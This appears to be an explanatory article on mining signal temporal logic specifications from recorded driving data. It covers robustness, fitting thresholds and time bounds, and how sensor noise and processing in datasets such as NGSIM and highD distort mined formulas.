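# Mining temporal logic specifications from recorded driving and sensor data

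## What is a mined specification, and why mine one?

Specification mining methods infer a precise description of a system's behaviour from recordings of that behaviour. The description is a formula in a logic, so a program can check it against any new recording. A mining procedure given several hours of sensor data from a car on a motorway might return a formula stating that the gap to the vehicle ahead never falls below 12 metres. The methods grew out of formal verification, the part of computer science that uses mathematics to determine whether a system behaves as its designers intended.

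Verification requires a statement of what the designers intended, and driving systems often lack one. An engineer who tests driving software in simulation has to decide what counts as a failure. A program can't check "keeps a safe distance" until someone specifies the distance, how long the car must keep it, and when the timing starts. Neider and Roy (2025), in *What is Formal Verification without Specifications?*, call the shortage of usable specifications a major bottleneck, because people still write them by hand, which is tedious and error-prone. Germiniani, Nicoletti and Pravadelli (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review on Mining LTL Specifications*, a review of 110 papers, add that writing them takes considerable expertise in reasoning with logical formulas.

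*Learning Temporal Logic Formulas from Time-Series Data* (Nenzi, 2023) starts from the fact that recordings are plentiful. Engineers already use them to train models that perform well but are hard to interpret, which is a serious limitation in a self-driving car. A person can read a temporal formula learned from the same data. But a mined formula is still a hypothesis about behaviour. It becomes a requirement, a statement of what the system ought to do, when someone adopts it and takes responsibility for it.

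### Signals, predicates and operators

A trace is one finite recording of how measured quantities change over time. Each real-valued quantity in it, such as speed or gap, is a signal. A predicate is a basic inequality over the signals at a single instant. For example, if d is the gap in metres and v is the speed in metres per second, then d ≥ 12 and d − 2v ≥ 0 are both predicates. The second holds when the gap is at least the distance the car covers in two seconds.

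Predicates are true at some instants and false at others. Signal temporal logic (STL), which Maler and Nickovic (2004) introduced in *Monitoring Temporal Properties of Continuous Signals*, combines them into statements about stretches of time. An older formalism, linear temporal logic (LTL), does the same for sequences of discrete steps. STL works in continuous time and with numerical inequalities, and it has three main operators:

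- Always, G[a,b] φ, holds at time t if the formula φ holds at every moment from t + a to t + b.
- Eventually, F[a,b] φ, holds at time t if φ holds at some moment from t + a to t + b.
- Until, φ U[a,b] ψ, holds at time t if ψ holds at some moment from t + a to t + b and φ holds from t up to that moment.

The formulas φ and ψ can themselves contain operators, and "not", "and", "or" and "implies" work in the usual way. F and G can be defined using until, with F φ short for "true until φ" and G φ short for "not eventually not φ". There are also past-time versions of these operators, which suit a program running in a moving car because it can evaluate them without waiting for future data.

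The language is especially useful when temporal operators are nested. Maler and Ničković give the example of a stabilisation requirement with two parts. The absolute value of a signal x must always stay below 6, and whenever a trigger rises, |x| must drop below 1 within 600 time units and stay there for at least 300. The second part becomes G(trigger rises → F[0,600] G[0,300] |x| < 1). A driving engineer could use the same pattern to require that, after another car cuts in, the gap recovers within a set number of seconds and then stays recovered.

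Some conventions differ from tool to tool. Bartocci, Deshmukh and colleagues (2018) point out in *Specification-Based Monitoring of Cyber-Physical Systems* that definitions of "until" differ on whether φ must still hold at the instant when ψ begins. When a time window runs past the end of the recording, they check only the part of the window that the recording covers. "Eventually" then fails if its condition was never met in that part, and "always" holds if its condition was never violated there. On a five-second trace, "always between 6 and 10 s, d ≥ 100" therefore counts as satisfied, although the trace contains no data for that window.

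### Robustness

A yes-or-no verdict discards most of the information in a numerical recording. Donzé and Maler (2010) observe in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals* that, for the condition x ≤ c, a value just above c and a value far above c count as the same violation. This is awkward when the data are noisy and the constants in the formula are partly guesses. In *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, Fainekos and Pappas (2009) compare two signals that both satisfy the requirement that after any drop below −10, the signal rises above 10 within two time units. One satisfies it comfortably, while the other satisfies it so narrowly that a little bounded noise is enough to make it fail.

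Robustness, usually written ρ, puts a number on this difference. For a predicate of the form f ≥ 0, it is the value of f at the given instant, so the robustness of d ≥ 12 is d − 12. The remaining rules build the number for a whole formula out of the numbers for its parts:

- "Not φ" reverses the sign of the robustness of φ.
- "φ and ψ" takes the smaller of the two values, and "φ or ψ" takes the larger.
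- G[a,b] φ takes the minimum of the robustness of φ over the window, and F[a,b] φ takes the maximum.
- φ U[a,b] ψ considers every moment in the window at which ψ might hold. For each such moment it takes the smaller of two values: the robustness of ψ at that moment, and the lowest robustness of φ on the way there. The result is the largest number obtained in this way.

Suppose that a car records the gap d once a second for five seconds, closing in on the vehicle ahead and then dropping back.

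| Time (s) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap d (m) | 30 | 24 | 18 | 14 | 16 | 22 |
| d − 12 | 18 | 12 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| d − 20 | 10 | 4 | −2 | −6 | −4 | 2 |
| Largest d − 20 from this moment to 3 s later | 10 | 4 | 2 | | | |

The formula G[0,5] (d ≥ 12) has robustness 2, the smallest value in the row for d − 12. This value comes from the closest approach, 14 m at 3 s. With a threshold of 15 m instead of 12 m, the robustness would be −1, a violation by one metre.

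The second formula is "at every moment of the first 2 s, d reaches 20 within 3 s", or G[0,2] F[0,3] (d ≥ 20). We calculate its robustness from the inside out. For each of the samples at 0, 1 and 2 s, "eventually" takes the largest value of d − 20 over the next three seconds, which gives 10, 4 and 2. "Always" then takes the smallest of these, so the robustness is again 2. The last sample determines the result this time, because from 2 s onward the gap doesn't reach 20 m until 5 s.

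Until works in the same way. Suppose the formula "d stays at least 13 m until it reaches 20 m, within 3 s" is evaluated at 2 s. Only the sample at 5 s reaches 20 m, and it exceeds that threshold by 2 m. Before then, d is lowest at 3 s, when it is 1 m above 13 m. The robustness is the smaller of these two margins, which is 1.

All these figures come from evaluating the formulas at the six samples. A tool has to use some rule to fill in the values between samples, and the choice of rule can change the robustness. If the tool holds each value constant until the next sample, the second formula's robustness stays at 2. If it joins the samples with straight lines, the gap is exactly 20 m at 1⅔ s and again three seconds later, with lower values in between, and the robustness falls to 0. The first formula's robustness is the same under both rules, because a straight line between two samples never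 goes below the lower one.

Robustness is a trustworthy measure for two reasons. It is sound, meaning that a trace with positive robustness satisfies the formula and one with negative robustness violates it, while a trace with zero robustness may do either. It also shows how much error the result can tolerate. Since G[0,5] (d ≥ 12) has robustness 2 on this trace, the formula also holds on every trace whose gap differs from this one by less than 2 m at every instant. So if the range sensor's error stayed below 2 m, the true gap satisfied the formula too. Where a predicate combines several signals, the margin applies to the combination. In d − 2v ≥ 0, for example, an error of 1 m/s in the speed changes d − 2v by 2 m.

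Fainekos and Pappas prove that the min and max rules give a lower bound on the disturbance that a signal can tolerate, but the bound can be very loose. The formula "d ≥ 15 or d < 15" is always true, yet at a gap of 16 m the rules assign it a robustness of only 1 m. A bigger problem for driving data is that this robustness doesn't measure timing margins. In the example, the gap recovered at the last permitted moment, but the second formula's robustness of 2 m doesn't show this. If the gap had still been 16 m at 5 s and had recovered to 22 m a second later, the formula would have failed. Donzé and Maler define a separate time robustness, which measures how far events can shift earlier or later before the verdict changes.

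Robustness is also fast to compute. The algorithms that Bartocci, Deshmukh and colleagues describe for a complete recording take time proportional to the number of samples. By contrast, proving that a system satisfies an STL formula on every possible run is undecidable even for simple classes of systems. Mining relies on computing robustness, which must be fast because a miner may have to evaluate thousands of candidate formulas on every trace.

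### How mining problems differ

Mining takes traces and returns a formula, whereas checking takes a formula and a trace and returns a verdict. The simplest way to mine is to start with a template, a formula in which some thresholds or time bounds are left open as parameters, such as p in G[0,5] (d ≥ p). The six-sample trace satisfies this template for every p up to 14, and this set of values is the template's validity domain for the trace. Choosing p = 14 gives a tight formula, which means the trace would violate it if p were any larger. The formula with p = 3 is also true of the trace but not very informative.

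*Survey on mining signal temporal logic specifications* (Bartocci, Mateis and colleagues, 2022) presents 15 mining procedures from 21 papers and sorts them mainly by whether the user supplies such a template. If the user does, the procedure only has to find parameter values. Otherwise it also has to find the formula's structure. Fan and Kong, in *Survey of Signal Temporal Logic Specification Mining*, write that working without a template is more flexible but often requires more computation and produces formulas that are harder to read. Researchers seem willing to accept these drawbacks, as nine of the fourteen papers since 2020 in Fan and Kong's tables use no template.

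Mining methods also differ in whether the traces are labelled. In supervised mining, someone has labelled the traces, either all as positive (acceptable behaviour) or some as positive and others as negative. In unsupervised mining, the procedure groups similar traces into clusters and learns a formula for each cluster. Terminology varies, and Nenzi uses "semi-supervised" when all the data show regular behaviour. The distinction matters for road data because recordings of ordinary traffic have no labels, and treating them all as positive means assuming that everything the drivers did was acceptable.

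Positive examples alone leave the problem badly underdetermined. Neider and Roy note that the smallest formula that fits any set of them is "true", which every trace satisfies. A miner therefore needs another criterion, such as preferring the strongest formula of a given size that fits. Negative examples rule out the trivial answer, but collecting them for autonomous vehicles may be infeasible or dangerous, since it would mean producing the situations that engineers want to avoid. Even with both kinds of example, a procedure can always construct a formula that lists the points at which the good traces differ from the bad ones. Such a formula classifies the sample perfectly but does not generalise to other traces, so Neider and Roy define the task as finding a minimal formula.

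Mining methods also differ in whether they can obtain new data. Passive mining works from a fixed set of recordings. Active mining has access to the system or a model of it, usually a simulator, and can generate the traces that would be most informative. Yang, Hoxha and Fainekos use active mining in *Querying Parametric Temporal Logic Properties on Embedded Systems*. They treat the search for parameter values as an optimisation problem over robustness and look for the ranges in which a property holds or fails on the system. Recorded traffic can't be mined actively, because nobody can rerun the same drive with the lead car braking harder. Twelve of Fan and Kong's fourteen papers use passive mining.

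Most procedures work offline and produce their formula once, while online procedures revise it as new traces arrive. An online miner would suit a fleet that uploads data every day, but the specification would keep changing.

### Origins in program analysis

Specification mining began with software. In *Automatic Generation and Checking of Program Specifications*, Nimmer (2002) observes that programs usually lack written specifications and sets out to recover them automatically. The best-known tool of that period is Daikon, by Michael Ernst and colleagues, which runs a program many times and reports conditions that held on every run, such as an index never being negative.

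The field takes its name from *Mining Specifications* (Ammons, Bodík and Larus, 2002), which is concerned with the order of events. One of its examples is a server program that communicates over a network. To use the network interface correctly, the program must create a socket, prepare it, accept connections, read and write, and then close everything, in that order. The program has a bug, a rarely taken exit that leaves the socket open. Most runs never take that exit, so most recorded traces are correct. The miner summarises the traces as a state machine, weights each transition by how often it occurs, and deletes the rare ones. After a person has inspected the result, a verification tool can check all paths through the program against it and find the bug.

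The paper explains why this requires an assumption. If the traces carry no labels and may include errors, any set of traces is compatible with any notion of correctness, so the learner has no basis for choosing one. Even a guarantee that every trace is correct would not be enough. E. Mark Gold proved that no learner can reliably identify a regular language (the kind of pattern that a finite-state machine can generate) from positive examples alone, because any finite list of examples fits a small language as well as a large one. Ammons and colleagues therefore rely on frequency, assuming that "common behavior is often correct behavior".

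It is reasonable to assume that common behaviour is correct in a program that has passed its tests, but this assumption is much less safe for traffic. Deleting rare behaviour would remove a legitimate emergency manoeuvre and keep a widespread bad habit. If the recorded driver is itself a learned system, we would also be assuming the correctness that the specification was supposed to check.

State machines over events are a poor fit for physical quantities, where the properties of interest are thresholds and durations. *Parametric identification of temporal properties* (Asarin, Donzé and colleagues, 2012) extended mining to continuous signals by introducing parametric STL, the version of the logic that allows templates. The paper describes its task as the inverse of verification: given one or more traces, find a specification that the traces satisfy. François Fages and Aurélien Rizk had earlier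 fitted numerical thresholds in a logic with discrete time steps. Asarin and colleagues made the time bounds adjustable too, so that a user could see trade-offs between thresholds and time bounds, such as a lower peak against a longer settling time.

The paper was written with biology and the analog parts of electronic circuits in mind, not cars. Biologists want a short, readable account of what they have observed, and engineers have to measure the properties of analog circuits. In both settings the formula only has to describe the observed behavior. The paper acknowledges that its method learns from positive examples only, since "nobody gives us impossible traces". It also warns that a search over formula structures would quickly lead to a combinatorial explosion unless it were limited to a small class of templates.

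### What people do with mined formulas

Bartocci, Mateis and colleagues divide the uses according to how well the engineers already know the system. For a familiar system, mined formulas can fill gaps in outdated documentation, confirm expected behaviour, reveal bugs or suggest new tests. For an unfamiliar one, they help people understand, model or reverse-engineer it. Four uses stand out in driving, and they have different requirements for the formula.

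The most direct use of a mined specification is as a monitor, a program that evaluates the formula while the car drives or afterwards on its logs. A very tight formula will cause false alarms. If the mined threshold is 14 m because that was the closest approach in the data, the next car to come within 13.5 m sets off an alarm, whether or not anything was wrong. Loosening the threshold reduces false alarms but makes the monitor miss more real problems.

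A mined formula can also act as a test oracle, the component that decides whether a test run has passed. Simulation produces far more runs than people can look at, and ranking them by robustness lets an engineer start with the near misses. A mistake in the formula does more damage here than in a monitor, because people notice false alarms but get no alert when an oracle that is too lenient passes a bad run.

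A mined specification can also explain a black-box component. Bartocci, Mateis and colleagues name machine-learned components as the typical case. Suppose that a learned controller always brakes within one second when the gap drops below 20 m. A formula stating this only has to be accurate to be useful, even if nobody would have chosen those numbers. Surprising formulas may be the most valuable. Germiniani and colleagues mention mined specifications that expose unexpected behaviour caused by design errors or deliberately inserted malicious code.

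The most ambitious use of a mined specification is as a draft requirement. Even if the specification describes the recordings accurately, an engineer has to judge whether the recorded behaviour is good enough to demand of the system. For example, G[0,5] (d ≥ 12) sets the same minimum gap of 12 m at every speed. A car covers 12 m in about 1.4 seconds at 30 km/h, but in less than 0.4 seconds at 120 km/h, which leaves a driver hardly any time to react. The six-sample trace satisfies the formula at either speed, and because it contains no speed signal, no procedure could have mined a speed-dependent gap from it.

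## How does a sensor recording become signals a formula can describe?

An STL formula refers to signals, so before anyone can mine a recording, software has to convert it into a table with a row for each instant and a column for each signal. A camera records grids of pixels, a lidar produces a cloud of points by timing reflected laser pulses, and a radar produces echoes with distances and relative speeds. The software uses this data to locate vehicles, then calculates their speeds and the gaps between them. Each step can lose or distort information, so a mined threshold may describe the processing more than the driving.

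### Filming from outside, logging from inside

Researchers have mined formulas from two public datasets of filmed motorway traffic. The older one, NGSIM (Next Generation Simulation), comes from the US Department of Transportation. In 2005, cameras on tall buildings filmed 45 minutes of traffic on Interstate 80 near San Francisco and another 45 on US Highway 101 in Los Angeles. The published files give each vehicle's position, speed and acceleration ten times a second. For *The highD Dataset*, Krajewski, Bock and colleagues (2018) used a drone to film 16.5 hours of traffic at six sites on German motorways, at 25 frames a second, and extracted the tracks of 110,000 vehicles. Each recording covers about 420 m of road, and a vehicle stays in view for a median of 13.6 seconds.

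A drone films from above, so no vehicle hides another, accuracy is the same in every lane, and drivers don't notice they are being filmed. But the drone that recorded highD flew only in sunny, windless weather between 8 am and 5 pm, so the dataset contains no rain and no night driving. A car that logs its own surroundings can record on almost any road in almost any weather, and it can follow one driver for hours. However, its accuracy falls with distance, nearby vehicles block its view of others, and conspicuous roof sensors may change how people drive around it. Krajewski and colleagues also note that two of the largest collections of on-board recordings, one covering more than 35 million kilometres, are not freely available.

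The source of a recording affects what a mined formula can be used for. A monitor in a moving car can evaluate only variables that the car can observe, but a formula mined from drone footage may refer to a vehicle that the car can't see. Logs from the car's own perception system avoid this problem but contain that system's mistakes. If the system never detected a pedestrian, the pedestrian is missing from the log, and "the distance to the nearest pedestrian is always at least 2 m" may hold even if the car hit that pedestrian.

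### From pixels to tracks

For highD, Krajewski and colleagues first stabilised the video, because the drone drifted slightly. A neural network then classified every pixel as vehicle or background, and the software drew a box around each cluster of vehicle pixels. On test images the network found about 99% of the vehicles, with about 2% false detections.

Detection treats each frame separately, so a tracking algorithm has to link the boxes into one track per vehicle. The highD tracker matches boxes in consecutive frames by distance and discards those without a plausible match. This removes false detections, though a similar rule could discard a real object that is only briefly visible. When a vehicle passes under a traffic sign, the tracker predicts its movement until it reappears. A tap on the brakes under the sign therefore leaves little or no trace in the data. Trackers can also confuse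 two vehicles, which makes a signal jump from one to the other.

Other filming systems lose more vehicle positions. *I-24 MOTION* (2023) compares the output of a camera system on an American freeway with hand-labelled video and with GPS from instrumented cars. About 95% of the true vehicle positions had a match in the output. For the rest, the system either missed the vehicle or placed it too far from its true position to match.

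Cameras that view the road at an angle add a geometric error. The software maps each image onto a flat road surface, but the roof of a lorry is several metres above that surface, so it appears in the wrong place on the map. Coifman and Li (2024), in *Partial trajectory method to align and validate successive video cameras*, compare these errors to shadows, since a higher point appears further from its true position. The errors also grow as the vehicle moves away from the camera, so the top of a departing vehicle seems to travel faster than the vehicle itself.

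### How a small position error becomes a large speed error

Cameras measure positions, so software has to calculate speeds from them. Suppose a car drives at a constant 20 m/s and a camera locates it every 0.1 seconds, with errors of up to 10 cm.

| Time (s) | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True position (m) | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Measured position (m) | 0.1 | 2.0 | 3.9 | 6.1 | 8.0 |
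| Calculated speed (m/s) | | 19.0 | 20.5 | 20.5 | |
| Calculated acceleration (m/s²) | | 0 | 30 | −30 | |

The speed at 0.1 s is the distance between the neighbouring measurements divided by the time between them, (3.9 − 0.1) / 0.2 = 19.0 m/s. Differencing a second time gives the acceleration, which at 0.2 s is (6.1 − 2 × 3.9 + 2.0) / 0.1² = 30 m/s², about three times the acceleration of free fall. At 0.3 s the car seems to brake just as hard, although it has neither accelerated nor braked.

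Thiemann, Treiber and Kesting (2008), in *Estimating Acceleration and Lane-Changing Dynamics Based on NGSIM Trajectory Data*, give a general rule for how position errors affect calculated speed and acceleration. If the position errors are independent with standard deviation σ, and the samples are Δt apart, the speed error has standard deviation σ / (√2 Δt) and the acceleration error √6 σ / Δt². With σ = 0.1 m and Δt = 0.1 s, these are 0.7 m/s and 24 m/s². Both errors grow with the frame rate, reaching 1.8 m/s and 153 m/s² at 25 frames a second for the same σ.

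The noise is a particular problem for "always", whose robustness depends on the single worst sample. If a miner fits p in "the speed is always at most p" to 20 seconds of this constant-speed drive, it will typically return a value about 2 m/s too high. Longer recordings are more likely to contain extreme noise values.

Smoothing is the usual remedy for noise. Thiemann and colleagues replace each value with a weighted average of its neighbours, with weights that fall off exponentially with time. They use a time constant of 0.5 s for positions, 1 s for speeds and 4 s for accelerations, because each differencing step amplifies the noise. They also advise calculating speeds and accelerations before smoothing, since smoothing positions first creates false speeds near the ends of a track.

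But smoothing also flattens real events. With a 4-second time constant, a driver who brakes at 6 m/s² for one second appears to brake at only about 0.7 m/s², so a formula for hard braking would miss the event. Smoothing also shifts positions. While a car brakes at 4 m/s², the 0.5-second filter places it about 0.6 m behind its true position. If the vehicle ahead keeps a steady speed, the recorded gap is then 0.6 m too large, which makes the driver look safer just when the gap matters most.

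highD uses a Rauch–Tung–Striebel smoother, which fits a model of constant acceleration to all the detections of a vehicle, including those that come later. A monitor in a moving car has no access to later measurements. Even if its sensors were as accurate as the drone's, it would see noisier or more delayed signals than the ones from which the formula came.

### Measured errors in NGSIM and highD

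Thiemann and colleagues found clear signs of such noise in NGSIM. In an early release, two-thirds of all accelerations were outside ±3 m/s², and one driver seemed to switch between hard acceleration and hard braking several times a second. In the later I-80 and US-101 files, about 10% of accelerations were still outside that range. The speeds in those files also cluster around values about 0.7 m/s apart, which Thiemann and colleagues suspect was caused by undocumented processing.

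Coifman and Li traced another error to the boundaries between cameras. Seven cameras covered the I-80 site, and neighbouring views overlapped by roughly 1 to 4 m. The NGSIM team assumed that each view began exactly where the previous one ended, so the data include each overlap twice. This creates false peaks in median speed near the camera boundaries in most lanes. The scales of neighbouring views also differed by up to 5%. The peaks disappeared after Coifman and Li retracked more than 2,500 vehicles by hand from the original video and corrected the alignment.

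The double counting affects gaps too. When the leading car has crossed a boundary and the following car hasn't, the recorded gap includes the overlap. At the largest overlap, a true gap of 9 m appears as more than 12 m, so it satisfies d ≥ 12.

Some errors coincide with the events that a safety specification is supposed to describe. *Spatial-Temporal Map Vehicle Trajectory Detection Using Dynamic Mode Decomposition* (2022) reports problems in NGSIM at almost every shockwave, a wave of braking that travels backwards through dense traffic. Krajewski and colleagues report that NGSIM sometimes assigns two vehicles driving side by side to the same lane, which makes overtaking look like a collision.

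The reported mean position error in highD is below 3 cm in each direction, which is less than a third of a pixel. This error was measured by comparing the network's boxes with boxes people drew on the same images, so it wouldn't reveal a mistake in the scale of the images. It also covers only positions. If errors of 3 cm were independent from frame to frame, differencing the positions at 25 frames a second would still give speed errors of about 0.5 m/s and acceleration errors of about 46 m/s². The smooth accelerations in highD therefore come largely from the smoother and its assumptions.

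Newer datasets often come with an internal consistency check. *The Swarm Intelligence Freeway-Urban Trajectories (SWIFTraj) Dataset* (2026) adds up the recorded speeds over time and compares the result with the recorded positions, which differ by 0.031 m on average. *Counterfactual Closing-Acceleration Risk* (2026) instead differences the columns of an aerial dataset from Nanjing. The differenced and recorded speeds agree to within 0.4% of the median speed, but the accelerations differ by 0.134 m/s², over a quarter of the typical acceleration in the data. Such checks can catch careless differencing, but they can't show that the columns match what happened on the road, since a camera overlap that inflated positions and speeds together would pass. *A New Method for Validating and Generating Vehicle Trajectories* (Coifman and Li, 2022) gives a 1 m error in a 100 m track as an example of an error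 that is hard to detect.

### Gaps, headways and time to collision

Most interesting predicates involve more than one vehicle. Thiemann and colleagues define the gap between two vehicles as the leader's front position minus the follower's front position minus the leader's length. Some datasets measure from front to front instead, which adds 15 m to the gap behind a 15 m lorry. Dividing the gap by the follower's speed gives a time gap, often called time headway. Dividing it by the closing speed gives the time to collision, which is the time until impact if both vehicles keep their speeds.

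These quantities combine the errors of two tracks. *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?* (2025), which checks tracks published by the robotaxi company Waymo against independently filmed traffic, treats the error in closing speed as the difference of two independent speed errors. If each speed error has a standard deviation of 0.7 m/s, the closing speed error has a standard deviation of about 1 m/s. When the gap is 20 m and the follower is 2 m/s faster, the true time to collision is 10 seconds, but an error of one standard deviation in the closing speed changes the result to 6.7 or 20 seconds. As the closing speed approaches zero, the time to collision grows without limit, so even a small error can change it greatly.

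A user can avoid dividing by the closing speed c by writing "The time to collision is at least 4 s" in the equivalent form d − 4c ≥ 0, where d is the distance between the cars. This form also gives a sensible result when the cars are moving apart. An error of 1 m/s in c changes its robustness by 4 m, however small c is.

Vehicles in neighbouring lanes add more columns. *Prediction of Lane Change Intentions of Human Drivers* (De Cristofaro, Hofbaur and colleagues, 2025) describes each highD vehicle together with up to eight surrounding vehicles, which gives 36 signals. Often one of those eight positions is empty, but the table still needs a number there. A distance of zero would look like a collision, and a very large distance would satisfy any minimum-gap rule.

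### Resampling, windows and normalisation

Signals from different sensors arrive at different rates, so the software resamples them to the same points in time. Keeping fewer samples can remove a brief event, and interpolating adds values that no sensor measured. The clocks also have to agree. If the clocks in two cars travelling at 30 m/s differ by 0.1 s, the gap calculated from their position logs is wrong by 3 m.

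Researchers then cut the tracks into windows, often of equal length. De Cristofaro and colleagues wanted to predict lane changes from the preceding seconds. With 1-second windows and predictions up to 3 seconds ahead, they obtained 9,517 examples of lane changes. With 3-second windows and predictions up to 6 seconds ahead, they had only 3,835, because many vehicles hadn't been in view for long enough. The time a vehicle is in view also limits the time bounds a formula can use. Checking that the gap recovers within 10 seconds and then stays recovered for 5 requires 15 seconds of data after the disturbance, but the median highD vehicle is in view for less than that in total.

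Preparing the signals also involves choosing which data to keep. Karagulle, Aréchiga and colleagues (2022), in *Classification of Driving Behaviors Using STL Formulas*, wanted to tell trucks from cars by their speed and time headway, so they discarded every vehicle that changed lanes. They then truncated the tracks to compare their methods with a tool that requires tracks of equal length. With 2,000 training vehicles, the test error of one of their methods rose from 11.3% on full tracks to 18.7% on truncated ones.

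Karagulle and colleagues also normalised the data by rescaling the signals to comparable ranges. The robustness of an "and" is the smaller of its two margins, and without normalisation those margins can be in different units. With a speed margin of 10 km/h and a headway margin of 0.5 s, the robustness would be 0.5 only because that is the smaller number. Normalising by the minimum and maximum makes the margins comparable, but it also makes them depend on the most extreme values in the data. If one faulty speed reading doubles the range, every other speed margin shrinks by half. Robustness is also no longer a distance in metres, so anyone who wants to compare it with a sensor's error has to convert it back.

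### Formulas about detected objects

The output of a perception system doesn't fit a table with a fixed set of columns, like the one used so far. For each frame, it lists the detected objects and gives each one an identity number, a class such as "cyclist", a confidence score and a bounding box. Objects appear, vanish and change class from one frame to the next, and plain STL can't refer to "every object in this frame".

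Dokhanchi and colleagues introduced Timed Quality Temporal Logic in 2018 to fill this gap. It adds variables that store a frame number and quantifiers that range over the objects in a stored frame. One can then write that any cyclist detected with confidence above 0.7 remains a cyclist, with confidence above 0.6, for the next five frames:

G x. ∀id@x ( (C(x,id) = cyclist ∧ P(x,id) > 0.7) → G y. ( (x < y ∧ y ≤ x + 5) → (C(y,id) = cyclist ∧ P(y,id) > 0.6) ) )

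Here "x." stores the current frame number as x, and ∀id@x means "for every object detected in frame x". C gives an object's class, and P gives the confidence. The formula relies on identity numbers, so it fails if the tracker gives the same cyclist a new number, even if the detector found the cyclist in every frame. It also fails when a cyclist rides out of the picture, unless it includes an exception for that case.

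Spatio-Temporal Perception Logic, by Hekmatnejad and colleagues, adds operations on regions of space, such as intersecting two boxes and computing the area of the overlap. An engineer can use it to require that the next frame contain a cyclist box that largely overlaps the one in the current frame, whatever its ID number.

People usually have to write such conditions themselves. Earlier work, for example, used hand-written checks that an object doesn't appear and disappear rapidly. *Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions* (Kang, Arechiga and colleagues, 2022) presents Fixy, a system that learns part of these conditions from labelled data. The user only names some features, such as the volume of a box or the speed of an object between frames, and Fixy estimates from existing labels how likely each value is for each class of object. It then scores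 a new track by the average logarithm of these likelihoods. A car-sized box that moves at a plausible speed scores higher than one that suddenly grows to the size of a bus.

When a detector reports a track that no human labelled, a high score suggests that the object is real and the labeller missed it. In unlabelled data, a low score suggests that the detector made a mistake.

Kang and colleagues tested Fixy on a public dataset from Lyft and on their own recordings, both labeled by commercial vendors. They found missing labels in 32 of the 46 Lyft scenes. Of the ten suspected errors Fixy ranked highest in each scene, 69% were real, compared with 32% or 39% for a hand-written check, depending on how they ordered its results. Fixy's advantage was smaller on their own data, at 76% compared with 49% or 71%. They searched one 15-second scene exhaustively and found 24 missing tracks, 18 of which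 Fixy had found. Fixy also found a motorcycle close to the car, visible for less than a second, that an internal audit had missed.

To test Fixy on detector mistakes, the researchers first removed every error that three hand-written checks could find. Of the top ten errors Fixy suspected in each of five Lyft scenes, 82% were real, and the detector had been up to 95% confident in some of them. When the researchers instead picked detections near a confidence threshold, 42% were real errors. These samples are small, but they suggest that learned conditions can find errors that people didn't think to describe.

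However, Fixy outputs a ranking rather than a formula that a perception system passes or fails. It also learns what is typical from labels that may be wrong. An unusual vehicle, such as a car towing a boat, could get a low score even if the detector has drawn its box perfectly.

### What the predicates leave out

If two traces agree on every chosen predicate at every instant, then every formula built from those predicates has the same truth value on both, because Boolean and temporal operators only combine the truth values of their parts. No miner using those predicates can separate the two traces, even if one is safe and the other dangerous.

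highD contains a likely example. Wang and Gao, in *Lane Change Inconsistencies in the highD Dataset*, examined 10,127 lane changes at the site that supplied 37 of the 60 recordings. In one direction, drivers were on average 0.23 m/s faster one second after changing lanes, while in the other they were 0.12 m/s slower. Wang and Gao suspect that the slower drivers were heading for an exit just outside the picture, but the dataset doesn't disclose where the site is. Without a signal for the distance to the exit, a miner can report that the two directions differ but can't express the reason.

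The form of the predicates matters as much as the choice of signals. If a miner can only compare one signal at a time with a constant, it can't express the rule that the gap should be at least the distance covered in two seconds. It can only approximate the rule with a series of thresholds, such as a gap of at least 30 m above 15 m/s and at least 50 m above 25 m/s. Adding time headway, the ratio of gap to speed, as a column solves this, but someone must already suspect that the ratio is important. Columns can also hold non-physical quantities, such as the number of pixels an object occupies.

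Including every relation between signals isn't practical either. De Cristofaro and colleagues use 36 signals, which form 630 pairs, and each pair could appear in predicates with any choice of coefficients. Someone has to decide beforehand which relations to include, and a miner can't find a rule that depends on a relation left out.

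## How are a formula's thresholds and time bounds fitted to recordings?

The template G[0,5] (d ≥ p) has one unknown, p, and needs no special fitting method. On the six-sample gap trace, it holds for every p up to 14 m, the closest approach. Fitting gets harder when a template has several unknowns, because a stricter threshold may fit the data only with a longer time bound. It also gets harder when all the recordings show acceptable driving or when nobody has labelled them, because a very loose formula then fits as well as an informative one.

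### The validity domain

The template G[0,2] F[0,τ] (d ≥ p) means that at every moment of the first 2 s, the gap d reaches at least p within τ seconds. Both p and τ are left open. The gaps on the trace are 30, 24, 18, 14, 16 and 22 m. For a fixed τ, we find the largest gap in each window of length τ that starts in the first 2 s. The smallest of these maxima is the largest p for which the formula holds.

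| τ (s) | Largest gap from 0 s | From 1 s | From 2 s | Largest valid p (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 24 | 18 | 18 |
| 1 | 30 | 24 | 18 | 18 |
| 2 | 30 | 24 | 18 | 18 |
| 3 | 30 | 24 | 22 | 22 |
| 4 | 30 | 24 | 22 | 22 |

The validity domain therefore contains every pair with p up to 18 m at any τ, and with p up to 22 m when τ is at least 3 s. On a chart with τ along the bottom and p up the side, it looks like a staircase with two corners.

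The corner at τ = 0 and p = 18 gives the formula "the gap is at least 18 m throughout the first 2 s". The corner at τ = 3 and p = 22 allows the gap to dip but requires it to return to at least 22 m within 3 s. Neither formula implies the other. A car with a steady gap of 19 m satisfies only the 18 m formula, while a car whose gap drops to 10 m and quickly recovers to 25 m satisfies only the 22 m formula. The two formulas are equally tight, and the trace provides no basis for choosing between them.

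With several traces, the validity domain is the set of parameter values for which the formula holds on every trace. If a second car keeps a steady gap of 20 m, the corner at 18 m doesn't move, but the one at 22 m drops to 20 m. One bad recording can ruin a fit in the same way. If a tracking error briefly gives one car a gap of zero, G[0,5] (d ≥ p) holds on the whole dataset only for p up to 0.

### Computing the domain exactly

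Asarin and colleagues showed how to compute validity domains exactly for recordings whose samples are joined by straight lines. Between 4 and 5 s, for example, the gap d is 6t − 8, so d ≥ p holds there when 4 ≤ t ≤ 5 and p ≤ 6t − 8. Each segment of the recording gives one such set of linear inequalities.

Temporal operators add quantifiers. "d reaches p within τ seconds of t" means that d ≥ p at some moment t′ between t and t + τ. On this segment, t′ must be at least t, 4 and (p + 8)/6, and at most t + τ and 5. A suitable t′ exists exactly when none of the three lower bounds exceeds either of the two upper bounds, which gives six inequalities without t′. This step is called quantifier elimination. Repeating it for each operator leaves a combination of linear inequalities that contain only the parameters.

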